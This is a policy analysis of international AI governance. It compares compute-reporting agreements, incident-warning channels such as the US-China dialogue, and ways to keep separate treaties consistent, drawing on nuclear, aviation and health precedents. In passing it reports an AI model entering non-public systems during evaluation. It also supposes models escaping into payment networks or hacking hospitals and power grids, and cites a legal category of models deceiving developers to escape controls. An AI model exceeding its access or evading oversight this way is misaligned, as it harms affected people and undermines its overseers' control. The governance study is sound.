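Governments need to know how many chips exist, and roughly where, before they can tell whether anyone is obeying a limit. They also need practice in checking declarations. Europe set up its network for monitoring air pollution before it adopted limits based on the damage pollution causes. An early agreement on compute reporting could help governments prepare for limits even if the first reports were incomplete, because a false declaration would give other governments a specific claim to challenge.

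A package may also come too late. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for theirs did not exist. Suppose governments needed four years to negotiate and ratify one. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would then produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5 times a year. After four years at that rate, quarterly sales would add nearly 40 times as much computing power as they do now, and inspectors would have far more hardware to find. The MIRI researchers cite the same trends as a reason to start building their coalition now, but that is a reason to act quickly, and governments can agree on reports faster than on a halt.

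The harder objection to a separate reporting agreement is that a rival outside it could not only free-ride on members' published figures but also use them to plan sabotage. Members can deal with this by sending figures only to governments that report their own, which makes the reports a club good. They can also begin with national totals and withhold exact locations.

Reciprocity alone would probably not persuade China to join. American companies announce many of their large data centres, so Beijing already knows much of what Washington would report, while Washington knows much less about China's. An honest Chinese report could also reveal to the United States chips smuggled in violation of its export controls, perhaps a third of China's stock. China would therefore have reason to demand a ban on using the reports to enforce export controls. The United States would find that hard to accept,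 because catching smugglers is one of its main reasons for wanting to know where chips are.

That is a valid reason to link issues, but it supports a much smaller package than the MIRI draft. Washington could offer legal access to some chips, or agree not to act on past smuggling, in exchange for accurate Chinese figures. Neither side would first have to accept a limit on training. The MIRI draft would also expose more secrets than reporting alone would, since inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips and would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the draft's risks.

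The MIRI draft would also make leaving difficult. During a 12-month notice period, a withdrawing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. That might keep members in, but it would make a government that doubted its rivals much more reluctant to join.

### Package proposals that begin in phases

The MIRI researchers do not expect governments to adopt their whole text at once. They say separate agreements would probably cover different parts of it, as with nuclear weapons, where governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later arms reduction treaties at different times.

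They also describe how the United States and China might get there, though they call the sequence hypothetical and do not recommend it:

| Stage | What the two countries would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Begin tracking chips, declare limited data and study ways to verify an agreement |
| 2 | Exchange confidential annual reports on major AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance |
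| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect |
| 5 and 6 | Solve the remaining safety problems, then develop superintelligence |

The first two stages amount to a compute-reporting agreement. In the second, other countries could begin disclosing voluntarily in a standard format. Scholefield and colleagues likewise think that, before a treaty exists, governments can require cloud companies to identify customers and report their compute.

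Some researchers prefer a framework convention with separate protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, would list the likely protocols at the start and set dates for negotiating them. This would partly address the worry that countries will agree on reporting and go no further, although setting dates for talks does not guarantee agreement.

Both sides would start with disclosure, so they are closer than their texts suggest. They disagree over whether governments should also commit to limits when they agree to disclose. A government that is undecided about limits has little reason to commit to them at that point.

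### Choosing among the structures

| Structure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Package of reporting, limits, verification and penalties | States that give up an advantage know that others must too | No state reports anything until the United States and China accept limits |
| Plurilateral reporting agreement led by the United States | It can cover 75% of computing power without China | Members learn little about the country that worries many of them most |
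| Separate reporting module, with limits in a later protocol | Reports can begin while governments argue about limits | Governments may never write the protocol |

The separate module is the best of the three, provided that members exchange reports only with one another. A state should be able to report without accepting limits, but it should have to report if it wants to join the protocol on limits. The ozone treaty's amendments have a similar condition.

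The protocol on limits should itself be a package of limits, inspections and penalties, because each would do little without the others. A state that could choose among them would accept the protection but refuse the inspections. The protocol should name the United States and China as states that must ratify it before it takes effect, because a percentage threshold, even one of 75%, could be met without China. Either state could then block the protocol, but a limit that left out one of them would probably fail anyway.

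The United States and a few partners could start the reporting module without China, with a 75% threshold, provided the text let China join later on the same terms. That offer would mean little if the founders built the module around enforcing American export controls.

The United States currently has no federal reporting rule, so other countries may have to start without it. Together they hold at most 28% of the world's AI computing power with China and about 18% without it. They can still copy the European Union and require compute figures from any developer that sells in their markets. These reports would cover many American models, but not data centres or models that companies train only for their own use.

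## Designing an agreement on incident sharing

Incident sharing should be the easiest of the three subjects to agree on, because a government that warns rivals about an AI system that has gone wrong mostly protects itself, while one that reports its computing power shows them how strong it is. But in drafts, "incident sharing" often covers three different duties, and states have different reasons for accepting each one.

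### Warnings, lessons and public reports

| Duty | Who receives the information | How soon | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | Any government whose people or systems are in danger | Hours | The signs of the incident, how to stop it and whom to call |
| Technical lessons | Members that have promised to keep them confidential | Weeks | Logs, causes, failed safeguards and fixes |
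| Public reporting | Everyone | Months | Totals, types of incident, and cases without names or secrets |

An urgent warning can be worth giving even to a rival. Suppose a model built in country A escapes into the payment network of country B. If A keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that B mistakes the intrusion for an attack and retaliates, doing A 100 units of harm, so the expected harm from silence is 10. A warning lowers the chance to 2% but embarrasses A, which adds 1 unit of harm, for an expected total of 3. A is better off by 7 even if B never warns it in return.

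A might stay silent if the warning would also teach B how to break into A's systems. Warnings should therefore describe the signs of an incident and how to stop it, but not its cause. A might also stay silent if it thought B could never trace the model.

Technical lessons take longer to prepare and reveal more, but they can prevent the next accident. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

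Members can withhold such lessons from outsiders, which gives countries a reason to join. Suppose ten countries each have six lessons a year to share, and each lesson is worth 1 to every other member but loses the sender 0.5. A member gains 54 from the other nine and loses 3 by sharing, for a net gain of 51, while an outsider gets nothing. Even with only two members, each would gain a net 3. But a member that shares nothing gets the full 54, so withholding lessons from outsiders doesn't give members a reason to report their own.

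Free riders can use public reports too, but this does little harm. The reports let researchers and voters see whether incidents are becoming more common and whether governments are doing anything about them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have begun with a proposal for AI incident warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept export controls on chips out of the talks. This was sensible, because each government wants the warnings whatever happens to the export controls. But a quarrel over tariffs could still interrupt the AI dialogue, because China's commerce ministry described the first round as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

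The two presidents approved the plan during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text uses "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to use its term. The administration uses the term to mean AI in general, so the difference in terms is harmless unless an official later takes "SI" to cover only the most advanced systems.

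Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

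Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November talks to settle which events each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so. It also proposed using the notifications to build a stock of cases from which both sides could learn how risks develop. Washington may be less willing to share such technical lessons than to send warnings, so it would be safer to set up the warnings first.

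It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. When a reporter asked for a date on 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred them to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release. A week later the governments still had not announced a separate date.

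The presidents met on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The main AI result Bessent reported was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention the incident channel in the remarks covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, but neither government had described a working channel.

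A channel between two countries also excludes other countries that an incident may affect. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a service that reports Australian Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records on individual patients. The developer was American and the system was Australian, so a warning would have had to go outside any channel that didn't include both countries.

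China's foreign ministry also prefers a wider forum, with the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance, but is willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Paris Declaration's signatories have only considered whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

### What the law counts as an incident

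A government can share only what it knows, and it will usually learn of a failure from the developer. Existing rules differ in what they require of developers.

| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework (2025) | An "incident" has caused harm; a "hazard" plausibly could | Whichever authority adopts the form | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The European Commission's AI Office | The Act: without undue delay. The Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
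| California's SB 53 | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The European row covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

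The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out a form with 29 questions, seven of them compulsory, covering matters such as what happened, how severe it was and who was harmed. Governments could use it as it stands for technical lessons and public reports. It would be poorly suited to warnings, because an official dealing with an emergency, such as an uncontrolled model in a power grid's systems, should not have to spend time on a questionnaire.

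*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds that the major powers are converging on prompt reporting. It cites SB 53, the window of about 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, and Chinese frameworks that require rapid reports. The finding is true in general, but the article presents SB 53 as covering theft of weights and loss of control without mentioning that both count only if someone dies or is injured. If a thief copied a frontier model but had not yet used it, the theft would not trigger that part of the law.

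GCSP also publishes a proposed common definition of an incident that includes unauthorised copying of weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and "behaviors outside intended limits". The last item is too broad for an alert system, since it would include a chatbot that answers in the wrong language. The proposed deadline of about 72 hours is too long. The article compares it with practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but only the international health rules allow a government about that long. The aviation and nuclear rules require notice as soon as possible. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report the more serious ones.

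### One intrusion under two definitions

Suppose country A requires developers to report an AI incident only if someone has been hurt, much as California does for loss of control. Country B requires reports of any unauthorised access by an AI system. The two countries share an alert channel. While a developer in A is testing a model, the model breaks into a hospital's network in A and a power company's network in B.

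| Day | What happens | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer finds the intrusions in its logs and disconnects the model | Nobody is hurt, so A's rule requires no report |
| 2 | The power company finds an intruder whose traffic comes from A | It has no sign that the intruder is an AI, so it files an ordinary cyberattack report |
| 3 | B asks A through the channel whether it knows of an AI incident | A checks its files and truthfully answers no |
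| 4 | B concludes that A's government attacked its grid | Nothing prevents this |

The warning fails to get from the developer to its own government on the first day. B's broader definition can't make up for that, because the power company lacks the evidence needed to apply it. The developer, which has that evidence, is under the narrower rule.

If the two countries swapped definitions, the developer would have to tell A on day 1, and A could warn B before the power company noticed anything. The definition in the developer's country therefore matters most. An alert agreement can work even if only a few states have strict laws, provided those are the states where frontier developers train and test their models.

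The trigger for a warning could be that a model has acted without permission on a system outside its developer's control, or that someone has copied its weights. It should not depend on whether harm has occurred. States could keep their own definitions of an incident for fines and lawsuits. They should also be free to send a warning marked "suspected", since the incident could be over before they are certain of its cause.

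### The nuclear precedent

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early notification that September. It took effect in October because it needed the consent of only three states. The convention requires a state to notify others "forthwith", directly or through the agency, of an accident that may release radioactive material across a border and affect their safety.

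A treaty on how safely countries must run their reactors took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. It relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. The shock of Chernobyl explains much of the notification convention's speed, but governments still took eight years after the accident to adopt a safety treaty. If they had insisted on adopting both together, they would probably have had neither in 1986.

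The notification duty is narrow, and it relies on the state where the accident happened to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants had released it. Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone, because the amounts reaching Europe were too small to endanger health. Other countries knew about the release from their own instruments, a backup that members of an AI agreement would lack unless they could detect incidents independently.

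### The aviation precedent

Aviation rules separate accident investigation from assigning blame. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft crashes must notify, with minimal delay, the states that registered, operate, designed and built it. Those states may send representatives to join the investigation, and its sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. An AI equivalent would involve the developer's country, the country of the company using the model, and the country where the harm occurred.

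A state that doesn't follow an international aviation standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, of the difference. This lets nearly every country belong to one system and see where the others depart from its standards. Filing a difference suits rules on report formats or how long an investigation should take, but it would ruin a warning system if states could use it to exempt the companies most likely to cause incidents.

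States also fail to carry out duties without declaring it. The airlines' trade association, IATA, has found that investigators published final reports on only about half of recent accidents. A technical exchange on AI should therefore set a deadline for an interim report, so that members learn something even if the final one never comes. The aviation annex sets a 30-day deadline for a preliminary report.

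### The health precedent

The International Health Regulations of 2005 bind their 196 parties by default, which brings in governments with no strong objection. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If the event may be a health emergency of international concern, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. WHO may also use unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them.

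That last power has been important, because governments often report late. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice that the city's health authority had put online. It then had to ask China for details, which arrived on 3 January. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus more than a week before a scientist published its genome on 11 January. In Guinea, an Ebola outbreak began in December 2013, but health workers did not identify the disease until the following March. A penalty for late reporting might have helped in China, but it would not have helped in Guinea, which needed laboratories.

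Because the regulations bind states to amendments by default but let them opt out, parties now apply different versions of one treaty. A state can reject an amendment within a set period and remain bound by the older text. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened this period. The United States rejected a larger set of amendments in July 2025, citing vague terms and its sovereignty, and a small number of other governments, including Italy and Israel, also refused them. The rest of the membership could still go ahead. In an AI agreement, such differences would be tolerable in rules on annual statistics but dangerous in the triggers for a warning.

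### Why incidents go unreported

South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, soon after finding it. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States moved to restrict travel from southern Africa. South Africa complained that it was being punished for good science. If a government reported a serious AI failure, other countries might similarly ban its companies' models. The government might also reveal how advanced those models are, or lose the use of a flaw that its intelligence agencies were exploiting.

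A company deciding whether to report an incident makes a similar calculation. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer sees a one-in-five chance that anyone will discover an unreported incident, the expected fine is at most $200,000. Reporting it could cost far more in lost customers and lawsuits. Some incidents also go unreported because nobody noticed them, or because a junior employee could not tell whether the definition applied.

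Confidentiality can ease developers' concerns about publicity and lawsuits, but they would still be reluctant to report incidents to a body that could fine them. California, for example, exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but they still go to the state. Aviation had a similar problem. After the TWA crash, the US aviation regulator set up a system for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report to a body that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the reports in 1976 and removes names before sharing the lessons. An AI exchange could also use an intermediary without enforcement powers.

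Denmark shows how much protection from penalties may increase reporting. In 2001 its parliament made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and shielded those who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection can't explain the whole increase, but rules that only threaten punishment rarely increase reporting sixtyfold.

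Protection needs limits, or a reckless company could report its own misconduct to escape the consequences. The American system waives penalties only for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, and it excludes accidents and crimes. An AI agreement could bar authorities from using a report as evidence but let them act on evidence they find elsewhere. Companies should lose the protection if they report late or leave out something important.

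To discourage members from staying silent, the others should stop sending lessons to any member that shares nothing. In the earlier example, a member gained 54 by sharing nothing and 51 by sharing. Under this rule it would gain nothing by staying silent, so it would do better to report. But a country with no frontier developers may have nothing to report, and the others should not expel it for that. It could certify each year that it had received no reports, and let other members review how it looks for incidents. Members should always send urgent warnings, even to those that don't report, because withholding one could hurt the state that withholds it.

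Members also need to estimate how many incidents they are missing, which they can do by comparing two independent lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 30, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers reported one in three of the incidents that researchers found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be 120. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. If a country's developers report almost none of the incidents that researchers find, its partners have a specific reason to question that country.

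### A structure for each duty

| Structure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Package with evaluations and compute reporting | States that want technical lessons would have to accept harder duties too | Warnings wait for disputes about data centres |
| Plurilateral agreement on all three incident duties | Members can trust one another with sensitive details | Endangered outsiders get no warning unless the text requires one |
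| Separate modules for warnings and lessons | Warnings can start between two rivals | Governments may stop after the easier module |

A package deal is the weakest choice for incident sharing. Almost every government would accept warnings for their own sake, so tying them to compute reporting gains little and risks a delay like that of the Pandemic Agreement. A government could more plausibly use technical lessons as leverage, by offering them only to states that require developers to test their models. But incidents are most likely in countries with lax testing, and if those countries were excluded, the other members would lose their reports.

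The duties to warn and to share lessons fit better in separate modules. The warning module should be open to every state and should require members to warn non-members in danger. It helps as soon as two governments join. The lessons module should start with states that trust one another, and admit any state that requires developers to report incidents and can keep shared information confidential.

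The lessons module should make public reporting a condition of membership. If reporting were optional, a government would take the confidential files and publish nothing. California's annual anonymised summaries, due from 2027, are a modest model.

Finishing an easy agreement first may reduce the pressure on governments to write a harder one, and the eight years between the two nuclear treaties give that concern some support. But countries had a notification rule during those eight years, and delaying it would not obviously have brought the safety treaty sooner.

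The United States and China could turn their channel into a first warning module without settling what else they will share. They would each have to name a duty officer, and they would have to agree on a trigger that doesn't depend on harm and a time limit for warnings of 24 hours or less. Each should also promise to warn any third country in danger. Regular test messages would show whether the duty officers respond.

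## Keeping separate agreements consistent

Separate agreements on incidents, evaluations and compute would have different members and start at different times. That alone does no harm. The chemical weapons treaty and the shipping treaties also have different members, and nobody minds. Fragmentation here means the coexistence of agreements on one subject with different members, definitions or duties that duplicate or contradict one another. Many scholars use the word more loosely. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) applies it to any patchwork of institutions that work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Almost every subject in world politics is fragmented in that sense, so the looser definition doesn't help negotiators decide when to worry.

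One contradiction between treaties lasted almost thirty years. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut greenhouse gases. Governments did not address the problem until the Kigali amendment of 2016.

Duplication mostly hurts small governments. Suppose three AI agreements each require four week-long meetings a year, and each meeting takes a week to prepare for. An official who covers all three spends 24 weeks a year on them. A large ministry can send three people, but a small one will have to skip meetings.

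Overlapping bodies also allow forum shopping, where a state or group takes an issue to the body most likely to give the result it wants. When UNCTAD tried to deal with intellectual property in trade, richer countries pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then into the WTO. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful shifts like this. Weaker groups can do it too, as when campaigners left the CCW to ban landmines. Forum shopping does the most harm when it lets a state or a company choose the weakest rule.

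### One body or many

Putting all of AI governance under one organisation would remove many of these problems. Cihon and colleagues use the history of trade and environmental treaties to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of doing so. They find that a central body saves money, makes it easier for poor countries and civil society groups to take part, and has more influence. The WTO, for example, became so powerful that environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

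Central bodies are also slow to create and hard to repair. In 1947 a small group of countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The number of parties doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Uruguay Round also covered services, intellectual property and much else, but that supports the case against negotiating many subjects together. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful states can afford to send lobbyists and diplomats to every forum when there are many. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than many separate bodies, but a badly designed one could be worse.

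Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, are more favourable to a patchwork. They study a "regime complex", political scientists' term for a set of overlapping agreements and bodies with none in overall charge. They accept that an ideal comprehensive treaty would work better, but they argue that governments can't get one when their interests differ widely, and that a patchwork should therefore be compared with the comprehensive treaty governments would actually accept.

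Their main evidence comes from Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, under which investors earned credits for cutting emissions in developing countries. Studies they cite suggest that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts. The parties found the rules hard to fix and had no rival scheme under the treaty to learn from. Kazakhstan also spent more than a decade trying to join the group of countries with binding targets so that it could trade emissions, but Kyoto's procedures kept it out.

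This is good evidence that a monopoly can fail, but weaker evidence that competition would have succeeded. Private programmes have since sold carbon credits under their own rules, and researchers have found that many of these programmes' forest credits also overstated the emissions saved. Buyers who only want a cheap certificate have little reason to look for the strictest programme. Developers choosing among safety tests may behave the same way.

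*The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) uses "fragmentation" in its loose sense and distinguishes three degrees of it, based on how badly the parts of a patchwork fit together.

| Degree | Links between institutions | Core rules | Major states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | Consistent | Support the same institutions | Ozone treaties |
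| Cooperative | A core institution, with looser ties to the others | Not in open conflict | Some stay outside but still cooperate | Climate agreements in 2009 |
| Conflictive | Few or none | Contradictory | Support rival institutions | Rules on plant genetic resources |

In the last example, the Convention on Biological Diversity affirms each state's rights over its own biological resources, while the WTO's intellectual property agreement strengthens private rights over inventions that may use those resources. Supporters of each approach then signed further agreements to advance it. The ozone treaties count as synergistic because the same convention and protocol governed every amendment, even though each amendment at first had fewer members than the one before. Only parties to an amendment could take part in decisions about it.

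Biermann and colleagues find no convincing argument for the conflictive kind, and call the synergistic kind a realistic second best. They also doubt that an early agreement among a few countries will grow. Two years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, only three of the 13 developing countries whose CFC use was rising fastest had joined. But nearly all of them joined later, after the members had offered money, so the example shows that a small agreement can grow, though its founders may have to reopen their terms. Their argument about fairness is more convincing. Small countries can bargain as a bloc in a large forum, but in a small one they face the great powers alone or aren't invited.

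These three works disagree more about what governments can achieve than about structure. All three accept separate agreements under a common framework if a single strong treaty isn't achievable. The ozone treaty provides evidence for both sides. It encouraged HFCs, but Keohane and Victor cite research finding that it still did more than Kyoto to limit warming gases. A body working on one problem can help or harm efforts on another, so somebody has to check its effects on those other efforts.

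### The argument over an AI network

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) opposes consolidating AI governance, on the grounds that developers themselves cannot predict what their models will be able to do and no single government or organisation has the expertise to keep up. It favours many linked bodies, which can try different approaches at once and carry on if one of them fails. Its model is the internet, which has no central governing body and relies on loosely connected organisations to set the technical standards that let its networks exchange data.

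The internet is a favourable case because everyone who connects a computer gains by using the same standards as others. Common formats for test results or incident reports create much the same incentive, but limits on training runs don't, since a developer may gain by ignoring them. Kerry and colleagues also concede that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws instead on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage water and fisheries through many overlapping institutions. In the cases that worked best, the users could usually watch one another and punish cheating. Rival governments can't watch each other's data centres nearly as well, so this evidence supports a network only once its members can check compliance.

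On the other side, Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that institutional design can't be separated from power. The UN counted seven leading AI initiatives in 2024 and found that only seven states, the members of the G7, belonged to all of them, while about a hundred belonged to none. Overlapping initiatives that seem usefully redundant to a rich country may not cover a poor one. Chesterman also points out that a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. That objection applies as much to a central organisation as to a network, and at their 2024 summit UN members had little interest in an ambitious central organisation and little money for it.

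*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is even more pessimistic. It accepts that overlapping bodies can govern commercial AI, but argues that better institutional design will not fix the division over strategic AI, because rivals lack shared norms, means of verification and openness about their capabilities. These obstacles are real, but they can change. American and Soviet scientists developed ways to verify limits on nuclear tests while their governments were still rivals, and Washington and Beijing have at least agreed in principle to warn each other about AI incidents.

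### A division of labour or a split

Governments now have an American-led group on supply chains, European-led texts on safety and rights, and a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the planned Shanghai body with 14 other AI institutions and texts. It adds points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracts points for emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, and the Shanghai plan +2.

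They also found that the Western-led bodies often admit only states that share certain values, while the Shanghai plan was open to any sovereign state. They conclude that China is building a second centre of AI governance. The membership finding is more informative than the scores. The formula subtracts safety from development, so a body that gives both high priority looks neutral, and two bodies with compatible jobs can look like opponents. The Chinese action plan does list "safety and controllability" among its principles. The scores also compare a founding statement with finished laws, and 29 states have since signed the Shanghai agreement.

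A division of labour is therefore possible. One group could secure chips, another could compare tests and a third could help poorer countries get access to AI. Some governments already support more than one group's texts, and the Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports that regional forums representing 62% of the world economy take a practical approach to shared safety goals. But the groups have few formal links, and the United States and China support different ones. These are two of Biermann and colleagues' three criteria for conflictive fragmentation. The third, contradictory duties, is hard to find so far, mainly because the texts impose so few duties. Whether the groups' duties conflict will become clearer when they write binding rules.

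| What to watch | Sign of a division of labour | Sign of a split |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Governments join bodies in more than one group | A group pressures its members to leave or avoid another |
| Definitions | Bodies adopt the same incident form or test format | Each writes its own for the same purpose |
| Test data | Regulators accept results from laboratories in another group | They reject those results whatever their quality |
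| Contacts | Secretariats exchange observers and run joint exercises | Invitations follow alliances |
| Duties | A company can obey all the rules | Obeying one group's rule means breaking another's |
| Gaps | New bodies take up neglected problems | New bodies repeat existing work |

The table builds on a monitoring plan by Cihon and colleagues, who would look for conflict and coordination between bodies, and for gaps in what they cover. They suggest surveying officials, mapping which bodies cite one another, and using software to find contradictions between texts. The OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could then review the results regularly, they suggest. The UN is the better choice for judging relations with the Shanghai organisation, since China doesn't belong to the OECD.

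### Devices that hold modules together

| Device | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | One model or incident counts the same way in every module | Vague compromises, and one mistake affects every module |
| One secretariat | Governments report once and deal with one office | Lobbyists have one target, and a funding dispute can stop all the work |
| Small compulsory core | Every party accepts a few basic duties | Each added duty keeps some states out |
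| Minimum number of modules | States can't take only the easiest one | A state that wants one module may take none |
| Mutual recognition | A developer can use one test in several countries | The weakest test can replace the others |
| Conflict clause | States know which duty comes first | Negotiators must rank their priorities in advance |
| Scheduled review | Members can correct rules that have aged badly | Opponents get regular chances to weaken them |
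| Merger condition | Modules combine once their members and rules have converged | Members of one module may have to accept the other's duties |

Conflict clauses matter most when two agreements have different members. Under the general law of treaties, if two states both belong to two incompatible treaties on the same subject, the later treaty normally prevails between them. If one state belongs to both treaties and the other to only one, the treaty they share governs their relations. A state that belongs to both treaties can therefore owe opposite duties to two partners.

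Suppose countries A and B exchange confidential compute figures, and country C belongs only to the incident module. A model running in B's data centre hacks into C's hospitals. A must warn C, but has promised B not to reveal where B's data centres are. A clause could give urgent warnings priority over confidentiality and limit them to what C needs to stop the attack. A could then pass on the network addresses involved but not the size of the data centre.

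A joint review might have dealt with HFCs, but no conflict clause would have, because using them broke no climate rule at the time. AI rules could have a similar side effect. If members required tests only before a model's release, developers might keep their best models for internal use, where outsiders would learn less about their failures. Reviewers who looked only at the evaluations module could report full compliance and miss this.

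Keohane and Victor would give the common framework tasks that suit universal membership, such as setting reporting standards and providing a place to negotiate. They would leave judging compliance to the specific agreements, because states make their most demanding promises there. For AI, the common secretariat should therefore keep the forms and definitions, while each module's members decide whether one of them has broken the module's rules.

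Merging separate agreements may take longer than designers hope. Cihon and colleagues note that scattered trade agreements took decades to come together in the WTO. A framework could require a vote on merging two modules once 90% of each module's members belonged to both. States that voted no should keep their existing duties. Otherwise the merger would impose new duties on them, as happened when the Tokyo Round codes became compulsory.

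### A combined design for AI

The following design puts these devices around the three AI subjects. Its numbers are illustrative, and negotiators would have to adjust them.

| Part | Main duties | Starts when | What outsiders don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core text | Use common definitions, name a duty officer, and declare each year which modules apply | Three states ratify | A vote on the definitions |
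| Incidents: warnings | Warn any state in danger within 24 hours | Two states join | Nothing is withheld |
| Incidents: lessons | Share causes and fixes in confidence, and publish yearly totals | Two states that require developers to report join | The confidential lessons |
| Evaluations: methods | Use common scoring and report formats, unless a state opts out | The core text starts | A vote on the methods |
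| Evaluations: testing | Test every frontier model sold in members' markets, and accept one another's results | Five states join, with three accredited laboratories among them | Recognition of their tests, and sensitive findings |
| Compute reporting | Exchange figures on large training runs, data centres and chip sales | Five states join that hold 75% of the world's AI compute on a fixed list | Members' figures |

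Governments that host frontier developers could add a separate agreement to give one another's testers access. Only states that already report their compute could join a later protocol on limits, which would need both the United States and China. People who favor a comprehensive treaty will find this too slow, but the design would allow a group to draft that protocol immediately.

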